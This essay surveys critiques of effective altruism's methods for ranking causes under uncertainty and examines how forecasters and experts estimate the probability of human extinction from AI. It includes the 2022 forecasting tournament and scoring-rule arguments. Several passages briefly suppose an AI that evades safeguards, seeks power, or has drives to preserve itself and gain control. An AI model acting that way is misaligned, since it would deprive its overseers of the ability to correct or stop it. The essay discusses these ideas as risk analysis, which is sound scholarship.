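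Smith is right about the name, but Karnofsky's practical advice still holds. A donor who thinks extraordinary successes are rare should discount a claim of extraordinary success, and discount it more when the evidence is poor. She can know this without knowing how large the correction should be, but the size matters when she has to rank a well-studied project against a speculative one. Effective altruists often believe that a few projects do hundreds of times more good than typical ones. If they are right, high estimates deserve a smaller correction than the bell curve implies, and the speculative project may still rank higher.

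Smith also objects to the probabilities that go into the estimates. When asked for the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He calls such figures "hazy probabilities". If he used this one to choose between research projects, the result would have the same hundredfold range, but the calculation would show only the compromise.

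Smith concedes that the curse also affects donors who choose without numbers. Someone who thinks that a problem is huge, and that a certain group needs little money and has a small chance of success, is still comparing rough estimates and picking the most attractive. Smith offers no formula of his own, but advises more suspicion of models used outside the range in which they have been tested. His argument is a strong reason not to take a ranking of speculative causes at face value, but a weaker reason to stop writing the estimates down, since other people can see how rough a written estimate is.

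### Doubts about values and other donors

In *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, a critique in the *Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy*, Stein (2023) grants that effective altruists are equipped to deal with uncertain outcomes, but thinks that even there they accept too much risk. He imagines someone who can bet $100 on one toss of a fair coin or make a hundred $1 bets on a colour at roulette. The coin has the higher expected return, $100 against about $95, but it leaves the bettor with nothing half the time, while losing all hundred roulette bets is practically impossible. The bettor could sensibly choose roulette, and someone who gambles with money meant for the poor has more reason to be careful.

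A donor who looks only at expected value can be ruined even when she knows the odds. Suppose she repeatedly stakes her whole fund on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it. After ten bets the fund is 22 per cent larger in expectation, but the chance that any money remains is about 1 in 840. Stein connects this appetite for risk with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed in 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. The fraud is better evidence about misplaced trust than about decision theory. Still, Stein's point about risk appetite counts against the claim that effective altruists handle risk well, though it doesn't bear on how they handle Knightian uncertainty.

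His main complaint is that they simplify the other kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about values. Suppose a religious charity can educate a child for $1,000 a year and a non-sectarian one for $800, and the local community prefers religious schools. A donor who treats all education as the same good will choose the cheaper charity. If she thinks the community's wishes matter, the extra $200 may be worth paying, and better data on exam results would not settle whether they do.

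Another kind of uncertainty concerns what other donors will do. In Stein's example, a deworming fund prevents one serious childhood illness for every $10. A road prevents none until donors have given $1 million, and then prevents 200,000. Stein argues that donors who think only about their own gifts will undervalue projects like the road. Careless donors would, but the two projects can still be compared by expected value. A gift of $1,000 to the deworming fund prevents 100 illnesses. The same gift to the road prevents more illnesses in expectation if it raises the chance of completion by more than 100 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. That change is hard to estimate because it depends on what the other donors think everyone else will give.

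Stein's example of uncertain probabilities is less successful. An act *x* can lead to outcomes worth 2, 1 or 0.5, with probabilities of 0.2–0.4, 0.6–0.7 and 0.2–0.4. An act *y* can lead to the same outcomes, with probabilities of 0.4–0.6, 0.1–0.2 and 0.4–0.7. Stein leaves the probabilities open and presents the choice as one that people with different attitudes to risk may make differently. But exactly one outcome will occur, so each act's probabilities must add up to 1. For *x*, the only possible probabilities are therefore 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which give an expected value of 1.1. The expected value of *y* is between 1.15 and 1.3, so *y* is better in expectation whatever the true probabilities are.

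A small change produces the difficulty he had in mind. Suppose a project is worth 2 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, and the alternative is certain to be worth 1. The project is better in expectation if its chance of success is above one third. If the evidence supports any probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the donor cannot tell from the evidence alone which to choose.

She could pay for research, but Stein warns that research can cost more than it saves. A donor with $100 might know that one of two charities does twice as much good per dollar as the other, but not which one. If she picks at random, she can expect to do as much good as $150 given to the weaker charity. If she spends $20 to identify the better one, her remaining $80 does as much good as $160 given to the weaker, so the research is worth buying. If the better charity were only 20 per cent more effective, she could expect to do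 more good by picking at random.

Stein thinks that effective altruists can repair most of these faults with existing tools. He is much less hopeful about their spending on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its outcomes, their probabilities and their values are all uncertain, and he suggests that people should ignore possibilities below some threshold of probability. But he says, without giving an estimate, that the risks of such AI are lower than the probability of natural disasters or another pandemic. Under severe uncertainty, people lack grounds for thinking that a danger's probability is either low or high, so they can't justifiably dismiss it as too improbable.

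### Lessons from other professions

Some critics think that effective altruists should look at how other people plan for an unpredictable future. *How to think about an uncertain future* (weeatquince, 2020), a pseudonymous essay on the movement's own forum, gives two examples. In the late 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military, began to use growing computer power for long-range planning. Its analysts found that they still could not predict the future, so they turned to plans that would work tolerably well in many possible futures. The second example is companies, which used to rank dangers by likelihood and impact. After the 2008 financial crisis, according to the essay, many financial firms largely dropped the likelihoods and asked how badly each danger would hurt them and how well prepared they were.

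The essay criticizes effective altruists for starting with expected value in global health, where they had good data, and then carrying it into causes with almost none. It recommends a wider range of methods, plans that people revise as the world changes, and more spending on general preparedness instead of particular dangers. It also says that estimates of how many people might live in the distant future, or how many stars they might settle, are almost useless.

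The essay's evidence is thin. The author admits to not being a historian and to taking some of the dates from Wikipedia. The stories show that other professions changed their methods, but not that their decisions improved. A bank also has a different task from a philanthropist. It can assume that every danger on its list might happen and strengthen itself against each. A donor with a fixed budget has to choose between asteroids, pandemics and malaria, and she can't decide how to divide the money from a list of vulnerabilities. The author partly accepts this, calling expected value useful for comparing different fields, and even doubts that the essay's advice would greatly weaken the case for working on extreme risks, because most methods for planning under uncertainty also favour preventing them. The essay supports using expected value as one method among several.

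Post-Keynesian economists, who build on Keynes's later work, have a more radical objection. Paul Davidson argued that economies are non-ergodic, which means that past averages are not a reliable guide to the future, because people's decisions keep changing the system. A financial market, unlike a roulette wheel, changes when the people betting on it adopt a new theory about it. George Shackle argued that probability has no proper use in decisions that destroy the conditions in which anyone could make them again. Hyman Minsky wanted institutions that limit the damage when people turn out to be wrong, such as central banks that lend in a panic.

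Applied to effective altruism, the post-Keynesian tradition would favour reversible projects and stronger institutions over projects that depend on one forecast. Existential risk closely fits Shackle's description, since nobody can repeat a decision that ends in extinction. But Davidson's argument is against deriving probabilities from past frequencies, which Bayesians claim not to need. To answer them, a post-Keynesian must also show that a personal credence should not guide action, and economic instability does not show that. Bayesians also keep their options open when they expect their credences to change, so they can accept much of the same practical advice. The two sides would disagree about an irreversible project whose very high expected value rests on a weakly supported estimate.

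Krishnan's remedy comes from business. In discussion with readers of his essay, he argued that effective altruists pick causes by analysis when they should run more experiments. He wanted many independent decision-makers, as in a market, and would not be satisfied with a more varied list of projects if a few people still chose them for being tractable. One reader suggested tradable certificates that would reward successful charities. Krishnan replied that better financial instruments were only part of the answer, and that the missing part was new ventures of the kind venture capitalists fund.

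This is good advice where people can see results. A venture capitalist doesn't need to know in advance which of thirty companies will succeed, because twenty-eight failures will become obvious and two successes may pay for them. Organizations that try to prevent extinction get no such signal, because humanity's survival through the century wouldn't show which of them, if any, had helped. Experiments can still show whether a vaccine works or whether a technique makes present AI systems easier to control, so Krishnan's method could improve parts of a project even when nobody can measure the project's effect on the probability of extinction.

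### When evidence runs out

David Thorstad criticizes the estimates of existential risk themselves. He worked for three years at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He admires the movement's work on poverty and disease, and he is a consequentialist, so he does not reject longtermism on moral grounds. He thinks effective altruists used to insist on rigorous evidence and have stopped.

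In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad says that a forecast depends on the truth, random error, and the biases that a forecaster shares with her community. He expects the truth to have little influence on forecasts about the far future, so he avoids making them, because he thinks people would take them too seriously. He has also noticed effective altruists changing their minds together, by factors of ten or more, about what is most likely to kill everyone. *Rogue AI & the relationship between reality and community orientations* (2022), a blog post that responds to Krishnan, makes a similar complaint about people who study AI risk and suggests that loyalty to the group has displaced attention to the world. Neither Thorstad nor the post measures this effect. People may change their minds together because they copy one another, or because they have all seen the same new evidence.

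Thorstad calls another pattern "regression to the inscrutable". When researchers look closely at asteroids, volcanoes and climate change, they usually conclude that none is likely to cause extinction. Concern then moves to engineered diseases and future AI, which are harder to study. Suppose someone gives five causes of extinction a probability of 2 per cent each, 10 per cent in all, and then learns that four are impossible. If she has separate grounds for the 10 per cent total, she should now assign all of it to the fifth cause. If she got the total only by adding up the five estimates, she should raise the fifth to about 2.2 per cent, which becomes the new total. Thorstad thinks effective altruists lack separate grounds for a high total.

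This is a sound objection to anyone who reaches a high estimate for AI by eliminating other dangers. But many people argue for a high estimate directly, for instance by claiming that a very capable system would seek power whatever its goal, and those arguments need a direct answer. Thorstad has written papers replying to such arguments, but only to ones that philosophers or computer scientists had formally published. He treats the shortage of academic papers as a sign that the case is weak, but his own experience suggests another explanation. Two journals rejected his critical paper on power-seeking AI, and one editor worried that publishing even a refutation would make the subject look respectable. If editors behave like this, the lack of published work is weaker evidence that the arguments are bad.

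Thorstad's mathematical criticism does not depend on anyone's view of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of 1 per cent would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Thorstad points out that this reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the average risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. A reduction that sounds tiny would therefore require extraordinary safety in every later century, while many effective altruists put the risk in the present century above 1 in 10.

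High estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more. Removing the risk from this century would raise that to five centuries. That is an enormous benefit, but to make it astronomical, longtermists have to assume that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low. Some expect that a well-behaved superhuman AI would reduce the risk this way. The longest written defence of that claim Thorstad could find was a comment of one or two paragraphs on an internet forum.

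Longtermists often reply that even a small chance of a long, safe future is enough, because so many lives are at stake. Thorstad answers that they can't give the same reply to every objection. If they assign a 1 in 10⁸ chance to population growing as they hope and an independent 1 in 10⁹ chance to the risk falling as they hope, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives shrink to an expected 0.1. However, nobody has evidence for probabilities that low either.

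Thorstad does not reject probabilities for existential risk altogether. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and Thorstad has said that, if he had to give a number, his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. He argues that species usually last for millions of years and that he knows of only one mammal, a rat on a single island, that a pandemic has wiped out. People with higher estimates can reply that this record does not include engineered viruses. Thorstad admits that he and effective altruists often agree within an hour that there is little evidence, and then find that they started from different priors. Smith identified this dependence on priors as a weakness of the Bayesian correction, and it affects low estimates as well as high ones.

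A donor who refuses to give any number must still decide where to give. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a $1 million programme against extinction would match the 200 lives the same money could save through mosquito nets if it reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in 40 million. If she chooses the nets only because she thinks they will save more lives, she has implicitly judged that the programme would reduce the probability by less than that. She may have other reasons, such as a duty to people already in need or a wish to see results. Working out the threshold lets her see which kind of reason she is relying on, but she may still have no good evidence about whether the programme meets it.

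## Where do the estimates come from, and can their accuracy be tested?

A donor choosing between funding extinction prevention and funding mosquito nets needs at least a rough probability of extinction, and people have published many such estimates. Some researchers extrapolate from recorded events using physical theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Others divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. When neither method works, researchers ask well-informed people for an estimate.

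### Records and physical theory

Nobody has seen an asteroid strike large enough to endanger civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe the rest of the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists use measurements from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how powerful an impact must be to darken the skies with dust and ruin harvests around the world. The frequency of impacts above that threshold gives the probability of a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

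A long record is much less useful without a theory to explain it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows this with a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law: with each tenfold increase in deaths, attacks become rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next fifty years.

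The blogger advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the line bends slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower. The exponent that sets the line's slope also ranged from 1.5 to 3 over the fifty years. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion. Astronomers have a physical reason to expect large impacts to resemble small ones, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that a plot to kill everyone would resemble a very large bombing.

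### Multiplying the steps

For a disaster without precedent, an analyst can list the events that would have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole chain. In the following example, two invented analysts apply this method to AI.

| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI far more capable than themselves by 2100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
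| Its aims conflict with human survival | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| People fail to stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Everyone dies | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.036 | 0.26 |

The analysts differ by at most a factor of two on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of seven. As titotal points out, multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce results that range over several orders of magnitude.

Analysts also tend to forget that passing one step makes passing the next more likely. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survives the first stage has shown that he is stronger than the experts thought. If Trump's chance had risen to 80 per cent at every later stage, his overall chance would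 have been 16 per cent. Similarly, an AI system that had evaded one safeguard would be more likely to evade another.

A chain also describes only one route to disaster. An analyst who leaves out other routes will underestimate the total risk, and one who divides a route into many steps can get a tiny probability without noticing why. The method helps people see where they disagree, but for AI they still have to rely on judgment for most of the numbers.

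### Asking people

Estimates of extinction risk can be wrong by much more than ordinary guesses. Titotal observes that someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population can still rule out both 500 and 20 billion, which limits the possible error. The probability of extinction from a given cause has no natural lower limit above zero.

The wording of the question can change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per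 cent to 1 in 30 million.

The percentage question may have led people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and the lightning example to think of very small ones. At least one set of answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The survey doesn't show how strongly wording affects experts. People who already hold a considered view, or who often work with small probabilities, would probably change their answers less.

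### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect expert judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

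The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and later argued with the other group. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Researchers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy about extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors addressed this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which recommends reciprocal scoring, a method that rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. A forecaster who expects the others to look for the truth, and has no better way to predict their answers, should look for it too.

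Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt it works for extinction, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters in later tournaments will also be able to predict each other's answers more easily, by repeating the published medians from this one.

These were the estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

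| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. The AI experts disagree even more among themselves. The upper quartile of their estimates is 48 times the lower quartile, and half of the estimates fall outside that range.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if participants looked for support for their existing beliefs once there was less danger of events embarrassing them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated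 how worried other people were. Some participants later gave more ordinary explanations, saying that they were tired by the time the two groups met and that comment threads were a poor place to settle a complicated argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller discussion with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

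### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the near future. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results of three tests of AI systems and to the result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

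| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on these questions, but across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

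Individual participants forecast much more accurately than a sample of educated members of the public, but not more accurately than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not outperform the trend formula, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The no-change formula would also predict that humanity will never die out, and that prediction would be correct for as long as anyone was alive to check it.

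Later surveys suggest that experts kept underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel what share of a set of hard programming problems the best AI system would solve. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

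A second example appeared a few months later. The research organization METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026 the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

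Some groups of forecasters have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The evidence suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, but the size of the error varies too much to correct future forecasts by a fixed amount.

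### From benchmarks to extinction

A person can be wrong about AI progress and right about extinction, because an estimate of extinction from AI combines two judgments:

Probability of extinction from AI = probability that people build AI capable of causing it × probability that it does so, if they build it

Benchmark results mostly concern the first probability, that such AI will exist. Suppose a superforecaster estimates the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent because she gives such AI a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2100 and, if it exists, a 0.76 per cent chance of killing everyone. If rapid progress convinces her that people will certainly build it by then, her estimate doubles to 0.76 per cent, which is still only about a quarter of the AI experts' median of 3 per cent. To reach that median, she must also think such AI is more likely to kill everyone if it exists. Faster progress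 might give her a reason to think so, since it leaves less time to develop safeguards, but she can't judge from a mathematics score how much weight to give that reason.

Changes in the forecasts of the institute's panel fit this distinction. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did. Yet 70 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States overall over the next twenty years.

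The tournament's organizers checked whether the people who were right about the near future were more worried about the distant future, or less, and found correlations close to zero. The test was too weak to show that all the long-run estimates are equally credible. It had only 38 questions, several of them measured the same surprise about AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy.

Many of the questions also could not have shown which side was more accurate. In an account of plans for later tournaments, the Forecasting Research Institute and Avital Morris acknowledge that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short run while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If both sides give an event a 70 per cent chance, its occurrence favours neither. A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.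 Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent, so a "yes" would favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one. A "no" would hardly count against that view, since both sides think "no" is the likely answer.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They don't object to people making such estimates, or to private donors and companies using them. But they think a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. A forecaster could justify an estimate with past cases, a theory or her own record of accuracy, but they argue that none of these is available.

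Car insurers have good past cases on which to base their estimates. Those estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which group of drivers they use, which is accurate enough for their business. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept, as Knight did, that events differ by degree in how well past cases can guide estimates.

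Theory has not provided a firm basis for estimating the risk from AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. This assumption is much less certain than the physics of an asteroid impact. Even if it were correct, it would not show whether people could control the AI.

The remaining source of estimates is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written and found speculation that anyone could produce. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They think a good record on other subjects doesn't help much. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would have a reason to believe it.

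Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters would discover a shared bias after a few elections, but nothing similar would correct a bias about extinction. This explanation is plausible, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure the effect, and selection can also make estimates too low. Superforecasters earn the title mainly on short-range political and economic questions, where dramatic change is rare, and they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation because people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

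### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument that nobody could detect such a bias from a forecaster's record. It relies on scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts against what happened. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry, and higher is better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the same forecast, she scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Under either rule, she does best on average by stating the probability she believes.

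Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always knows and states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that she says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They say that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

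These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. A forecaster who by chance gets many questions as unpredictable as a coin toss will score worse than one who gets easier questions, however skilled she is. They calculate that this luck contributes a variance of about 0.1 per question. If *e* is G's lowest forecast, here 0.01, F's average advantage per question is only of order *e*² under the logarithmic score and *e*³ under the Brier score. The number of questions needed grows with the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it is of order 1/*e*⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/*e*⁶ under the Brier score.

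An examiner could avoid most of this noise by giving both forecasters the *same* questions. Whenever the true probability is 1 per cent or more, they make the same forecast and get the same score, so luck affects them equally and cancels out. They differ only on an event whose true probability *p* is below *e*. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about *e* − *p* if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(*e*/*p*) if it does. Averaging over all questions gives:

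Logarithmic score: mean gap ≈ *e*²/4, variance of the gap ≈ *e*²/4

Brier score: mean gap ≈ *e*³/3, variance of the gap ≈ *e*⁴/3

For a 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead, the total gap should be about 1.64 times its standard deviation. The examiner therefore needs roughly:

Number of questions ≈ 2.7 × variance ÷ (mean gap)²

This equals 10.8/*e*² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/*e*² for the Brier score.

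| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 10⁸ | About 10⁵ |
| Brier | About 10¹² | About 10⁵ |

A hundred thousand questions is still far more than anyone will answer. But F and G give identical answers to 99 per cent of them, so those questions can't help tell the two apart. An examiner who could pick out the events with true probabilities below 1 per cent would need only about a thousand questions.

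If the events are much rarer than 1 per cent, she needs fewer still. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a 1 in a million chance, and none happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply about three occurrences and only a 4.9 per cent chance of none (0.99³⁰⁰). The second's imply that there will almost certainly be none, so the result favours the second by about 20 to 1. A single occurrence would reverse this. Under the logarithmic score, it would lower the second forecaster's score relative to the first's by as much as about 900 non-occurrences would raise it.

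So overestimates of rare events can be detected, but it is hard to find 300 events comparable to extinction from AI. An examiner could ask about specific volcanic eruptions, freak accidents and sudden changes of government. This would expose what titotal calls humility bias. For example, a man named Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, so he thinks it would be arrogant to give Yellowstone less than a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. If Ed gave 5 per cent to every unfamiliar danger, his record would soon show that he overestimates them.

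A forecaster who passed the test could still be wrong about AI. She may give volcanoes 1 in 14,000 and AI 1 per cent because she thinks the arguments about AI are stronger, and her record on volcanoes doesn't show whether they are. Passing the test would at least show that she doesn't round every small probability up to 1 per cent. The test can therefore detect a bias about rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor claim is impossible, but it doesn't answer their objection about reference classes.

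The Forecasting Research Institute and Avital Morris also propose measuring how well people estimate very small probabilities. They note that people usually treat these probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about the event. They propose testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities, and asking whether a danger is more or less likely than, say, being struck by lightning. The simulations would supply as many rare events as researchers wanted, but these events would not resemble the loss of control over AI.

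Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the logarithmic score encourages an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range, but it rewards her for reporting the average. They think she will play safe because the score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. If she thinks 1 per cent and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right, she should report 0.5 per cent. That is close to the high end, but it is also the probability she would use to calculate expected value, so the score has not biased her.

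### Numbers, words and inaction

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, defends such estimates. She argues that people make claims about the future with or without probabilities, and, like Scott Alexander, she finds numbers clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people misread numbers too. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. The example also supports Hickman, because without the number people would not have known how much risk Khan considered low.

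Hickman also values changes in a forecast. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some newspapers and magazines published articles confidently predicting that Russia would not invade. The Metaculus forecast is good evidence for political forecasting, where events settle the question within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of that kind but object that forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way.

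She suggests that people could instead agree in advance how certain events would change their estimates. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 per cent. The sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, while the worried person gives it 80 per cent. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI rises to 1 in a thousand and the worried person's to 10.2 per cent.

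The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1 per cent chance and the disaster a 1 in a million chance, the attack can raise her estimate of the disaster by at most a factor of 100, to 1 in 10,000. To end at 1 in a thousand, she would have to start at 1 in 100,000 or higher. Her suggestion is still sound, and the mistake shows one advantage of writing the numbers down, since nobody could have found it if she had written only "very unlikely".

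Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help under a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make one more likely. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

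This objection is right about the probabilities, since an unreliable estimate of 10 per cent is not evidence for 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to the political principle that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must bear the burden of proof. A critic might answer that companies building a dangerous technology also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. That dispute is about how to decide without a trusted probability, and better forecasts would not resolve it.

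### Why the experts disagree

Experts did not move closer together during the tournament, so they probably disagreed for reasons beyond having seen different evidence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a deeper cause by asking 111 people with training or experience in AI about nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent, with drives to preserve itself and gain control.

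Despite their disagreements, about 77 per cent of respondents, including most of the academics, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention even if the most alarming estimates of it are too high.

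Field also found that many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (15 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of the rest).

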